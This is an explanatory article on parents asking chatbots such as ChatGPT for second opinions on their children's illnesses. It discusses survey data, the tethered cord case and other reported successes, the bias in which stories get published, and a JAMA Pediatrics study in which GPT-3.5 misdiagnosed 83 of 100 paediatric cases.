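# Parents using chatbots for diagnostic second opinions on their children

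## What does a parent ask for when seeking a second opinion from a chatbot?

A second opinion is a new assessment of a case that a clinician has already assessed. Parents have usually gone to another doctor for one, but some now use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. They enter the child's history and test reports and ask what is wrong.

ChatGPT gave one mother the correct diagnosis for her son after 17 doctors had failed to explain his symptoms. He had tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue fixes the lower spinal cord in place. But when Barile and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 published paediatric cases, it got 83 wrong (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2024).

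Both can be true, since a tool that fails on most hard cases may still solve one that 17 people could not. How either fact applies to a family depends on what the parent wanted to know, which differs from parent to parent.

### Three requests

People often run these questions together:

1. What could this long, unexplained illness be? "My daughter has had stomach pain for two years and every test is normal. What are we missing?"
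2. Is this new symptom urgent? "He is four, he has a fever and he is breathing fast. Do we go in tonight?"
3. Is the doctor's diagnosis right? "They say it is asthma, but the inhaler does nothing. Could it be something else?"

A parent who asks how urgently a new symptom needs care is, strictly speaking, asking for triage rather than a second opinion, because no clinician has seen the symptom yet. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. At that point, naming the disease matters much less than checking for a red flag, which is a symptom or sign that calls for urgent examination whatever the most likely diagnosis. The dangerous mistake is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the child needs.

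A long illness usually leaves more time to find the cause. The parent wants possible diagnoses to take to a doctor, so a list that ranks the right condition fourth may still be useful, though the wrong entries cause worry and perhaps some needless tests. A parent who doubts an existing diagnosis needs the evidence for and against it. A bad answer can lead that family to stop a treatment that was working or continue one that will never work.

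A good score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on the others. A model could rank rare genetic disorders superbly and still advise the parent of a child with meningitis to wait until morning. One message can also contain more than one request. If a girl has had back pain for two years and today cannot pass urine, her parent may well ask about the long-standing pain, although the new symptom is the urgent one.

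All three requests appear in surveys of adults. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 22% to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor. The last figure matches the third request only loosely, because people can read about a diagnosis without doubting it.

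*Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization of a Large Language Model–Based Pediatric Health* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,074 sessions that the caregivers of 8,266 children held in 2025 with Xiaoyi, a free paediatric assistant that a children's hospital in Chongqing, China, developed with a technology company. Caregivers asked about symptoms in 48.8% of the sessions, for help reading medical reports in 15.7% and for triage in 15.6%. Fever came up in 34.7% of the symptom sessions and cough in 29.9%. The study had no category for children whom doctors had already failed to diagnose, but they probably accounted for a small share of the sessions, since fever and cough were the most common symptoms. Parents may ask a general-purpose chatbot for different kinds of help.

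Erol and Erol (2026), in *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached*, collected written answers from 30 parents in Türkiye who had children under three and already used AI tools. One parent turned to AI "when I suspect my child has an unusual health problem". Another used it to interpret ultrasound and test results while waiting for the doctor's appointment. Several asked whether a behaviour or a height was normal for the child's age, which is a milder question than a request for a second opinion but can lead to one.

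### How doctors reach a diagnosis

A doctor starts by taking a history, asking what began when, what makes it worse, and what runs in the family, and then does a physical examination. The doctor uses this information to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The doctor then uses test results to re-rank conditions or rule them out, and often asks the family new questions after a surprising result.

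How much a test result proves depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the children being tested. For example, if a hypothetical disease affects 1 in 1,000 children with a certain complaint, and a test detects 95% of those who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't, then for every 1,000 children tested it will flag about one who has the disease and 50 who don't. A positive result therefore means about a 2% chance of disease. If history and examination first narrow the group to one in which a quarter of the children have the disease, the same result means about an 86% chance, and the history and examination have contributed more to the diagnosis than the test.

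A chatbot can ask for a child's history, propose a differential diagnosis, suggest tests, and comment on the reports of tests the child has already had. The history includes only what the parent has noticed and chooses to type. The chatbot cannot examine the child, for example by pressing on the abdomen, tapping a knee or watching the child walk, and it cannot take blood or perform a scan.

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 41% of adults who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. These uploads give a chatbot more of the information a doctor has, but not all of it. A scan report is one radiologist's reading of the images, and if that reading missed something, a chatbot given only the words "normal study" cannot find it.

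### Where the chatbot's list comes from

A chatbot is a program built on a language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a word from the text so far. Further training makes it more likely to produce answers that people rate as helpful or that pass some check. When a parent sends a message, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

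A chatbot can produce a list of possible conditions because textbooks, case reports and patient forums mention certain findings and diseases together, and the model learned those associations in training. It may link an unusual cluster of symptoms to a disorder that a general paediatrician sees once in a career, which is the main reason to expect any help from it with an illness that has long gone unexplained.

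The same process explains the fluent errors. The model assigns probabilities to wording, so a false sentence can be as probable as a true one, and the basic procedure has no step that checks the finished sentence against the child's condition. The order of the list also need not reflect how common each condition is, since doctors publish case reports about unusual cases and seldom about ordinary constipation. Many current systems generate lengthy reasoning before the answer or search the web. Both can remove errors, but the final answer is still generated fragment by fragment and sounds equally confident whether or not errors remain. Researchers call the invented statements hallucinations. Earl, a first-year paediatrics resident and father of two, warns parents about them in a blog post for Baylor College of Medicine, along with outdated information and overconfident answers. For a sick four-year-old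 at 2 a.m., he recommends calling a nurse line and says parents should save the number beforehand.

### Why children are harder to diagnose

What counts as normal changes as a child grows. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but concerning in a ten-year-old. When a doctor strokes the sole of a baby's foot, the big toe normally goes up, but in a school-age child the same response points to a problem in the brain or spinal cord. Even a child's weight means little without their age and sex, and preferably their earlier measurements.

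Xiaoyi made errors of this kind even though its developers had adapted it to paediatrics and gave it each child's date of birth. After paediatricians had made a round of corrections, Wei and colleagues still found feeding volumes and food textures unsuitable for the infant's age. They also found questions that no child of that age could answer, such as ones that required a one-year-old to report abdominal pain.

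Young children cannot describe their symptoms, so an adult does it for them, and the adult's account includes some interpretation. A parent who writes "she has stomach ache" may have seen her cry and draw up her legs after meals. A doctor in the room can watch the child and revise the parent's description, but a chatbot has only that description and perhaps a photograph.

Most rare diseases are genetic, and many first appear in childhood, often with a few unspecific signs that only later form a recognisable pattern. A search for a diagnosis that takes years and involves many clinicians is called a diagnostic odyssey. EURORDIS, an alliance of rare disease patient organisations, surveyed about 6,500 patients across Europe. The results, published in 2024, showed an average of just under five years from first symptoms to diagnosis. That average leaves out families who are still searching.

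When a child has been ill for years and the usual tests have not explained why, the family may need a list of unusual conditions, because a rare disease is more likely than it would be with a new cough. If a child has had a fever for three days, nearly everything on the same list would be a false alarm.

### How many parents ask

In polls, between a quarter and a third of US adults report using AI for health, depending on the question. Gallup's figure, from Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, covers the 30 days before the interview (AP, 2026). The second of KFF's two 2026 polls, in May, found that monthly use had risen since June 2024, when it was 17% (KFF, 2026).

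| Poll | Fieldwork | US adults | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Oct–Dec 2025 | over 5,500 | AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | AI for physical or mental health information or advice, past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice, at least monthly | 29% |
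| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

None of these four reports gives a separate figure for parents. KFF (2025) and *The Washington Post* surveyed 2,716 parents in July and August 2025, but the published findings on children's health information concern social media and include no figure for chatbots.

Among smaller or less rigorous polls, the highest figure comes from Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), a Harris Poll of 2,057 adults. It found that 83% of parents with children under 18 used AI tools for medical information, compared with 52% of other adults. The poll counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI tools, and the parents may have been asking about themselves rather than their children. Age probably explains part of the difference between parents and other adults,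 since 77% of adults under 46 used the tools, compared with 40% of baby boomers.

*AI and Parenting*, from the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, reports on 1,004 US parents in April 2026, of whom 81% had used AI for parenting tasks. The most common use was health or medical information, at 53%. The hospital does not specify whether that is a share of all the parents or only of those who used AI; if it is a share of users, the figure for all parents is about 43%. Nearly a third of the parents had at some time followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of that group, or about one parent in eleven overall, had done so on a health matter. The hospital gives no sampling method, so these numbers are rough.

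Very few parents went to a chatbot first in mid-2025. Verasight's *Parents turn to doctors first for their kids' health advice* asked 1,000 adults for "the first source of information you turn to" on their children's health, and 1.5% named an AI chatbot. Excluding the 26% who had no children, 2% named a chatbot and 53% named a doctor. This is consistent with the hospital's much higher figure, because parents can see a paediatrician first and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion.

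Conversation logs don't rely on people's memories, but they seldom separate out questions about children. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. According to *Health Check*, Microsoft AI's summary of the findings, one in seven conversations about symptoms or managing a condition was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, ageing parent or partner. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorted health conversations in four countries by whose health they concerned, and found that women asked on behalf of a dependant much more often than men. These questions made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's in Nigeria, and 9% and 4% in Pakistan.

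None of these polls asked parents whether they had consulted a chatbot about an illness that doctors could not explain. The closest figure is about adults and their own care. Raynes and Maese report that 21% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days said one reason was that a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

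## What happened in the tethered cord case and others like it?

Courtney Hofmann, a mother of two in the American Midwest, is the best-known parent to have asked a chatbot about a child's unexplained illness and found the right diagnosis. TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* made her son Alex's case public in September 2023. In November 2024, Hofmann and Holly Gilmer, the paediatric neurosurgeon who treated Alex, told the story again in *Partners in Diagnosis*, an episode of the medical journal podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds. The two accounts mostly agree about the illness and the long search, but differ on what happened once the family reached Gilmer.

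### Seventeen doctors in three years

Alex's pain began when he was four, during the COVID-19 lockdown and soon after Hofmann bought a bounce house for her children. The nanny told her that he needed Motrin, a brand of ibuprofen, every day and had "gigantic meltdowns" without it. He was fine when he took it. Then he started chewing on things, so the family went to a dentist.

Most of the clinicians in TODAY's account found an explanation within their own field. The dentist ruled out tooth trouble, suspected that Alex was grinding his teeth and suggested an orthodontist who specialised in blocked airways. The orthodontist found that his palate was too small, making it harder to breathe at night, and fitted an expander. He improved for a while. When he stopped growing taller, the paediatrician blamed the pandemic. A neurologist attributed his severe headaches to migraine. Because he was always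 exhausted, an ear, nose and throat doctor checked whether his sinuses or airway were disrupting his sleep. The paediatrician did notice an imbalance between his left and right sides and sent him to physical therapy. Hofmann had also noticed that Alex stepped with his right foot and brought the left along behind.

The physical therapist suspected a Chiari malformation, an abnormality at the point where the skull meets the spine. Hofmann raised this with a new paediatrician, two internists and a musculoskeletal doctor, but again made no progress. The therapist may have been partly right, since Hofmann said in the 2024 interview that Alex has a borderline Chiari as well as a tethered cord.

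Alex was born with a clue to the diagnosis, a small pit in the skin at the base of the spine called a sacral dimple. Gilmer told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that paediatricians who see one in a newborn usually order at least an ultrasound, though a normal ultrasound doesn't rule out a tethered cord. Alex, who is adopted, had one newborn examination at birth and another in his new family's home state. Both missed the dimple, as did the doctors he saw after the family changed paediatricians. When he later failed the gross motor part of a kindergarten skills test, Hofmann was told that every child develops in their own time. When she pointed out that his gluteal muscles were unequal, she was told the difference was too small to matter. Many doctors told her that this was how little boys behaved, or that the pandemic was changing all children.

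Gilmer's lists of the signs of tethered cord include a mark over the lower spine, uneven buttocks, a dragging leg and back pain. Alex had all four at some point, so his case was not especially obscure. But by Hofmann's account, no doctor ever saw all the signs together. An appointment lasted 22 minutes, and the family spent 18 of them bringing the doctor up to date from memory. When Hofmann went as a working mother, doctors told her that she didn't know her own child. She then tried dressing like a stay-at-home mother but felt that they took her less seriously, and she eventually brought her father along.

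The family had already reached the right specialty before seeing Gilmer. Hofmann recalled seeing orthopaedic surgeons, rheumatologists and other neurosurgeons, and neurosurgeons are the doctors who operate on tethered cords.

### What Hofmann asked ChatGPT

Shortly before Alex's seventh birthday, Hofmann was looking for photographs to show her mother and couldn't find one in which his smile reached his eyes. She collected his records from eight electronic systems into one file and compiled a single list of symptoms from her own notes. Then she put everything into ChatGPT and asked what was wrong with him.

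ChatGPT returned three possibilities, and Hofmann asked it to explain what each meant. She could enter only text, not the scans, so she went through the MRI report line by line. Radiologists usually describe everything they see and then list the findings that need attention. Hofmann looked for anything the radiologist had described but left off that list, copied it in separately and asked what else it could be. One such finding was at S2, the second segment of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. She asked what diseases affect that spot. She also told ChatGPT that Alex would not sit cross-legged, which had made her suspect a structural problem.

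Hofmann knew that chatbots invent things. She asked the same question in several ways to see whether the answers were consistent, and when ChatGPT cited material, she searched Google to check that it existed. She had followed the debate about AI bias in hiring through her work in human resources, and she never told ChatGPT that Alex was a white male. She also entered several ages for him, a questionable precaution with a child, although an answer that stays the same across ages may be less likely to be a fluke.

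She then read other parents' stories on social media. Families of children with tethered cord syndrome described something that sounded like Alex's illness, and she joined their Facebook group. She also learned of two surgeons with a strong reputation for treating the condition, and one of them, Gilmer, saw Alex two weeks later. Within six weeks of the night she used ChatGPT, Alex had an operation to detach the cord from where it was stuck. TODAY reported that he was still recovering a few weeks after the operation, and by late 2024 his mother called him "a new kid".

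### Where the accounts disagree

According to TODAY, Hofmann told the new neurosurgeon that she suspected tethered cord syndrome, and the surgeon pointed out on Alex's MRI where the spine was tethered.

Gilmer remembers it differently. She told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that Hofmann "didn't actually mention tethered cord to me". At the first visit, Alex had scattered symptoms and back pain that came and went, and the diagnosis wasn't clear. By the second visit, the pain was more constant, was keeping him out of school and had not improved with physical therapy. Gilmer ordered an MRI and a CT scan of his lower back because of the pain, with the dimple already known. She saw the tethered cord and told his mother. Hofmann answered that ChatGPT agreed. Hofmann, who took part in the same interview, did not dispute this version.

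They also disagree about the earlier scans. In one interview, Hofmann said that Alex had had about six MRIs, that one radiologist read them all and missed the tethered cord, and that no doctor before Gilmer had opened the images. Gilmer said in the same interview that Alex had never had an MRI of the lumbar spine, even though his mother had spent three years asking for imaging of his whole brain and spine. If Gilmer is right, the radiologist can hardly be blamed for missing the tethered cord, because the scans did not cover the lumbar spine.

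Both women may be partly right. The report that Hofmann pasted into ChatGPT mentioned S2, so at least one earlier scan probably reached the sacrum. A scan of the pelvis or hips could have done so, and might have shown a gap in the bone without giving a proper view of the cord. Such a gap occurs in spina bifida occulta, the hidden form of spina bifida, which Alex also has. This is a guess, and neither account settles it. Gilmer is the better witness on which scans existed, because she had to decide what to order. Who said what in the consulting room is harder to judge. TODAY published its story only weeks after the operation, when memories were fresh, but the podcast has the surgeon's own words.

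What ChatGPT achieved depends on whether the existing images showed the tethered cord. If they did, ChatGPT used only the radiologist's words to suggest a condition that the radiologist had missed in the images. The podcast's hosts took roughly this view, and one of them said that all the information needed for the diagnosis was already there. If nobody had scanned the lower back, the decisive information was missing, and ChatGPT contributed by leading the family to a surgeon who obtained it.

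In Gilmer's version, she is also a more independent check on ChatGPT, because she hadn't heard its suggestion and couldn't be swayed by it. But Hofmann had chosen a surgeon known for treating this one condition, who was therefore more likely to think of it.

In a smaller discrepancy, Hofmann described something almost like a birthmark at the top of Alex's buttocks that nobody had noticed in 2023, but by 2024 she was calling it a sacral dimple. Neither account makes clear whether she knew about it when she wrote her symptom list, so it is uncertain whether ChatGPT had one of the most telling signs. Neither account includes a transcript of the conversation. Entering Alex's details into a current chatbot would not settle the matter, because newer models have probably been trained on articles about him.

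Later retellings added errors. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT diagnosis pinpoints child's illness* claims that other doctors struggled because Alex could not speak, but then describes him as able to say that sitting cross-legged was hard. Gilmer's remark to TODAY had been about young children in general. The Daily Beast's *No, OpenAI's ChatGPT Can't Replace Your Doctor* quotes one person on X who took the case as proof that "AI saves lives today" and another who thought ChatGPT was probably already better at diagnosis than many doctors.

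### The cases reported in 2026

Hilary Eaton's seven-year-old daughter Olivia had seen even more doctors. *150 приемов и 49 врачей* ("150 appointments and 49 doctors"), on the Latvian site Jauns.lv, retells in Russian a story from the US magazine *People*. A newborn screening test pointed to a hearing problem, and at about nine months a fuller test found that Olivia could hear only very loud sounds. She developed late and was often ill. When she was nearly two, she still could not crawl or walk normally and shuffled along the floor sitting down.

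At one point Eaton was booking more than 150 appointments a year, and 49 specialists took part in Olivia's care. Doctors considered muscular dystrophy. One doctor noticed that Eaton's own joints were unusually flexible, which suggested that Olivia might have a connective tissue disorder, but targeted genetic tests did not lead to a diagnosis. The family's insurance would not cover broader testing, so the parents found a company to sequence her whole genome.

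Eaton has a scientific education and works in biotechnology, where she had started using ChatGPT. She entered Olivia's medical history, test results and genetic data along with her own observations, and asked for possible connections. She also asked for technical explanations with sources so she could check them. ChatGPT pointed to possible immune problems, including common variable immunodeficiency (CVID), in which the body makes too few working antibodies. It also identified genetic findings to examine with her doctors.

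The doctors investigated, and a clinical laboratory independently checked the findings. Further genetic assessment confirmed CVID and helped confirm a rare neurological syndrome. Olivia now has monthly antibody infusions. Before treatment, she had missed so much school that her parents received letters about it, and in the following school year she missed about three days.

Eaton then asked ChatGPT which specialists Olivia's team might be missing, and it suggested a neurologist, among others. When Olivia later developed tics, Eaton used ChatGPT to prepare for the neurology appointment, and it suggested asking about an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The neurologist agreed, and the EEG showed abnormal activity, much of it during sleep. With treatment, Olivia began to sleep through the night.

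Eaton's case is the more impressive of the two in one respect, because ChatGPT helped more than once and independent tests followed each time. Its weak point is that Jauns.lv doesn't mention whether any of the 49 specialists had already measured antibodies. CVID is rare, affecting about one person in 25,000 according to the Immune Deficiency Foundation, but repeated infections are a common reason to run that test on a child. If none of the specialists had run it, ChatGPT suggested an ordinary step that they had all skipped, whereas it did something harder if some had and the results were normal at the time.

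Eaton insists that ChatGPT neither diagnosed Olivia nor replaced her doctors. Headlines gave it more credit. By 17 September 2026 the story had reached Slovakia in Noviny.sk's *Stovky návštev lekárov bez výsledkov. Matke pomohla umelá inteligencia odhaliť diagnózu dcéry* (2026), whose title says artificial intelligence helped the mother uncover the diagnosis.

Press reports also linked a chatbot to the diagnosis of Lily, a child in Bath, England. She has multisystemic smooth muscle dysfunction syndrome (MSMDS), a disorder related to the gene ACTA2. It affects smooth muscle, which works without conscious control in places such as the blood vessels, bladder and pupils. Goldsmith (2026), in *Rare Vascular Disease*, reports fewer than 100 known cases.

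Other mothers have identified this same disease from the medical literature. Patient Worthy's *Rare Community Profiles* (2023) describes Dixie, who found a paper on only five patients, with symptoms that included pupils that do not constrict in light. She persuaded her son's doctors to run a genetic test, and he was diagnosed at three months old, as roughly the 30th person known to have the condition. Lydia Anderson, the mother in Goldsmith's article, is a former cancer researcher who also identified her son's illness by reading papers.

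These two mothers' cases make it harder to say how much a chatbot adds for MSMDS. Few diseases cause fixed pupils, so a determined parent with a search engine has a fair chance of finding the right paper. Alex's main complaints included pain, headaches and tiredness, which fit hundreds of conditions, and searching for each one separately would give a parent too many results to sort through. A chatbot should have more of an advantage there because it can consider all the symptoms at once.

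The case of Evangeline Williams's son was urgent. ChatGPT raised the possibility of a stroke, a hospital sent the boy home, and doctors later confirmed a stroke. Hofmann could spend a night researching and wait two weeks for a surgeon, but a child who may be having a stroke needs to be examined at once. The most useful thing a chatbot can do in such a case is raise the alarm, provided that somebody acts on it. The case is therefore more relevant to triage than to diagnosing long illnesses.

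OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes stories of this kind too. One on its educational site, OpenAI Academy, is about an adult, Lauren Bannon, who entered her symptoms and months of blood results and asked what mimics rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, and told her to get tested for a particular antibody. Her clinician resisted because her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted, and her antibody level was about six times normal. OpenAI treats that result as confirmation, but about one adult in ten has raised levels of this antibody, and many of them have a thyroid that works normally. A positive test after a chatbot's suggestion is stronger evidence for some diseases than for others.

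| Patient | What went in | What ChatGPT suggested | Who confirmed it | Whose account it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, nearly 7 | Records from eight systems, a symptom list, lines from an MRI report | Three possibilities at first; tethered cord syndrome, then or later that night | Gilmer, from MRI images | His mother's and his surgeon's, in TODAY and NEJM AI Grand Rounds |
| Olivia, now 7 | Medical history, test results, genetic data, her mother's observations | Immune problems, including CVID; later an EEG | Her doctors and a clinical laboratory | Her mother's, in *People*, retold by Jauns.lv |
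| Lauren Bannon, adult | Symptoms and months of blood results | Hashimoto's disease and an antibody test | A blood test that she pressed her clinician to run | Her own, published by ChatGPT's developer on OpenAI Academy |

In every row, the account of what ChatGPT wrote comes from the person who used it. Doctors and laboratories can confirm the disease but not what ChatGPT wrote.

### How much of the credit belongs to the chatbot?

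Hofmann did much of the work in Alex's case before ChatGPT answered, by combining eight sets of records and three years of notes into one document. No doctor had ever had such a document, and a paediatrician with an hour to read it might also have thought of tethered cord. Nobody tested this, so we don't know how much of the success came from the model and how much from the document.

She also did some of the diagnosing herself through the questions she asked. When she asked which diseases affect S2, she had already picked out the base of the spine as a place to look, and tethered cord is a much more likely answer to that question than to "my son has headaches and is always tired". Eaton did something similar by having Olivia's genome sequenced, which gave ChatGPT information that most families don't have.

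The parents' group helped Hofmann choose among the possibilities, and this is probably the least reliable step in the story. Everyone in a Facebook group for tethered cord has a child with tethered cord, or believes so. A mother who reads there will find many children who sound like hers, but not the children with the same pains and tiredness who turned out to have something else, because their parents joined other groups. The resemblance was little more than a reason to see a specialist, and Hofmann treated it that way.

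Gilmer examined Alex, watched his symptoms change between visits, ordered scans of the correct part of his back, interpreted them and treated him, none of which a chatbot or a Facebook group could do. By her account, she reached the diagnosis without hearing about ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT's main effect was on which doctor the family saw. That may have helped a great deal after three years of specialists who looked at other parts of the body.

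Gilmer thinks ChatGPT helped Hofmann by raising a possibility that no doctor had mentioned to her. She said that it won't help a parent rule out diagnoses and that "the value is mentioning everything". She thinks doctors often keep a possible diagnosis to themselves to avoid worrying a parent, and she objects to this when the parent has already been worrying for three years. Hofmann had similarly complained to TODAY that nobody would even give her a clue about what the diagnosis could be. Gilmer hopes developers will not alter the models to leave possibilities out. She accepts that some suggestions will be clearly wrong and that a doctor will then have to check them and explain to the parent why they don't fit.

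This division of labour makes sense for a program trained on a wide range of text but unable to examine or test a child. Andrew Beam, a Harvard researcher who later co-hosted the podcast, suggested to TODAY that ChatGPT may not share a human doctor's blind spots. In Alex's case, though, rewording an old report could not have confirmed or ruled out a tethered cord if nobody had scanned the cord.

But Gilmer's view assumes that a doctor is available to rule out the wrong possibilities, and that the extra ones are easy to check. As a surgeon, she also meets families near the end of their search, so the parents who bring her a chatbot's suggestion are mostly those for whom a tethered cord is at least plausible. A general paediatrician sees the others, including parents who bring a list of twelve rare diseases for a child with an ordinary stomach ache. Hofmann worries about them too. When asked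 what concerned her most about patients using these tools, she named hypochondriacs who will think they have everything.

### Which parents and which stories reach the public

Hofmann has two degrees from the University of Michigan and 15 years' experience as an entrepreneur. Her family had what she called gold-level insurance and could pay for care out of pocket. Eaton works in biotechnology. Lydia Anderson, who used papers rather than a chatbot, had been a cancer researcher. When the podcast's hosts asked Gilmer whether many parents were using ChatGPT as Hofmann had, she answered "Not yet" and called Hofmann a phenom, someone you don't meet every day.

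These skills matter because they help parents catch wrong answers. Hofmann checked whether the references existed, and Eaton could follow a technical explanation and judge its sources. A parent who can do neither may receive the same text and be unable to tell which parts to ignore. After the conversation, parents also need confidence, and often money, to get a specialist to act on a chatbot's idea. Less privileged parents can benefit too, and if anything, a parent who can't pay for a 17th opinion has more need of a free one. But the published cases come from people who are good at this, so they give too favorable a picture of how it goes for everyone else.

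The people who spread the stories also have reasons to do so. Hofmann told TODAY that she wanted to help other families in her position. Families with a very rare disease often want attention for it, with good reason, because attention attracts research money and other patients. ACTA2 Alliance UK, a charity linked to Lily's parents, raises funds for research into gene therapy for MSMDS. Olivia asked her mother whether telling her story might lead someone to make a medicine for her. These motives make a striking recovery far more likely to reach a newspaper than a chatbot conversation that led nowhere, though they don't make the stories false.

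OpenAI has a commercial motive, so its stories are worth reading closely. OpenAI Academy's *From decades without answers to a diagnosis in weeks* (2026) describes Probably Genetic, a company that uses a chatbot built on OpenAI's models to collect families' information and funds free at-home genetic tests. One of the families is that of Betsy Minium, whose daughter Kali had the development of a three-month-old when she was about a year old. The title sounds like another case of a chatbot solving a mystery, but a laboratory test is central to the service, and the chatbot is used to direct people to it.

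OpenAI Academy's *Nasha Fitter is using ChatGPT to help rare-disease families find answers* (2026) describes a diagnosis made without ChatGPT. Fitter's daughter Amara was diagnosed at nine months old with FOXG1 syndrome, a genetic disorder, and Fitter went on to help launch a research foundation. She later used ChatGPT in her work for other families. Both articles describe worthwhile uses, but someone who skims the titles could think ChatGPT had found two more diagnoses.

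### The missing denominator

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million parents ask a chatbot about an illness that doctors can't explain, and that one in 10,000 gets a strikingly good answer that doctors then confirm. If all 100 of those families tell their stories, newspapers can run two a week for most of a year. Readers who never hear about the other 999,900 parents may well conclude that the method works.

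Now suppose that only 10,000 parents ask and one in 100 succeeds. There are again 100 stories, although the chatbot is a hundred times as good. In general the number of published stories is

stories = parents who ask × success rate × share of successes that get published

and a newspaper reader sees only the left-hand side. None of the three quantities on the right is known for parents of undiagnosed children. The first could be large, given how many adults use AI for health information, but most of them are not asking about a child whom doctors have failed to diagnose. A handful of famous cases in three years is what one would expect from a very good chatbot that few such parents use. It is also what one would expect from a mediocre one that a great many use.

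The stories also leave out the failures. Some of the 999,900 parents would have lost an evening and learned nothing new. Others would have pursued a wrong suggestion, and a few children might have come to harm. If one in 20 of these parents took a wrong suggestion to a doctor (another invented number), that would be about 50,000 appointments, or 500 for every success. Perhaps 500 appointments would be worth it to end one child's years of pain, particularly if the families would have made most of those visits anyway. But the published cases are equally compatible with five appointments per success and with 50,000.

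The same gap affects the Williams case. A chatbot that mentioned stroke to every parent who described a child with sudden weakness or a bad headache would be right about every such child whose stroke a hospital then missed, and each of those families would have a true and alarming story to tell. It would also frighten many parents whose children had migraine and were rightly sent home. Someone would have to count the false alarms to tell this chatbot from one with good judgement.

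Confirmed successes like Alex's show that a chatbot can sometimes help with an illness that doctors couldn't diagnose. They also suggest that a chatbot is more likely to help when the signs are already in the records, nobody has put them together, and a specialist can check the suggestion with a definite test. But these cases can't show how often chatbots succeed. To measure that, researchers have to run a model on a fixed group of patients and report the failures along with the successes, as studies of published cases and of hospitals' undiagnosed patients can do. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) covers one study of patients with long-unexplained illness.

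## What did the study with the 83% error rate measure?

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies*, a short paper published in *JAMA Pediatrics* on 2 January 2024, tested ChatGPT on 100 cases. Barile and colleagues, at Cohen Children's Medical Center in New York, marked every answer. The model they tested is now long out of date, and few parents will ever bring this kind of case to a chatbot.

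### How the test worked

The study used 100 case challenges, which are real, usually difficult cases that medical journals publish as diagnostic puzzles for doctors. According to Live Science's *Want to ask ChatGPT about your kid's symptoms*, they came from *JAMA Pediatrics* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and dated from 2013 to 2023. The researchers pasted the text of each case into ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, with the prompt "List a differential diagnosis and a final diagnosis." ChatGPT therefore had to list possible diagnoses and choose one.

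Two physician researchers compared ChatGPT's answer to each case with the diagnosis the doctors in that case had reached. They marked 17 answers correct and 72 incorrect. They labeled the other 11 "did not fully capture diagnosis" because those answers were related to the correct diagnosis but too broad to count as correct. The 83% error rate includes both the 72 incorrect answers and these 11.

Medical Dialogues' *ChatGPT has low diagnostic accuracy in pediatric cases, finds JAMA study* describes a case from the third category, an infant with a draining lump on the side of the neck. ChatGPT answered "branchial cleft cyst", a lump that forms when the neck develops abnormally before birth. The doctors had diagnosed branchio-oto-renal syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause such cysts and also affects the ears and kidneys. "Too broad" is an odd label for this mistake, because ChatGPT identified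 one part of the illness and missed the rest. A family with only ChatGPT's answer might have the cyst removed and never have the baby's hearing and kidneys checked.

Axios' *ChatGPT had a high error rate for pediatric cases* (2024) reported that 47 of the 83 wrong answers (56.7%) were diseases of the right organ system. Those answers could at least point a family towards the right kind of specialist, but the standard is loose, since migraine and a brain tumour belong to the same organ system.

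A different 100 puzzles would have given a somewhat different score. If these were drawn at random from a large set of similar cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% score is about 11% to 26%. GPT-3.5 fails most such puzzles anywhere in that range, so an unlucky draw can't explain the poor result. The interval doesn't account for how the researchers worded the prompt or marked the answers.

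### The teenager with scurvy

The best-known error involved a teenager with autism who had a rash and painful joints. The doctors diagnosed scurvy, which is caused by a severe lack of vitamin C. ChatGPT's answer was immune thrombocytopenic purpura, in which the immune system destroys the platelets that help blood clot. Patients with this condition bruise and bleed easily.

A doctor needs several steps to get from this teenager's autism, rash and sore joints to scurvy. Many autistic people eat a very restricted diet because they can't bear certain textures, and a diet with almost no fruit or vegetables contains too little vitamin C. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, and without enough collagen, small blood vessels leak, which causes bleeding into the skin and pain around the joints. Autism is a clue to what the teenager eats, but it wouldn't help in a search for diseases that match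 the symptoms, because it isn't a symptom of scurvy.

ChatGPT's answer fits the rash reasonably well, but it leaves the joint symptoms mostly unexplained and doesn't take the autism into account. A doctor could usually have corrected it with a platelet count, which is low in the immune disorder but normally not in scurvy. A chatbot that asked about diet might have corrected itself, but the test didn't allow questions.

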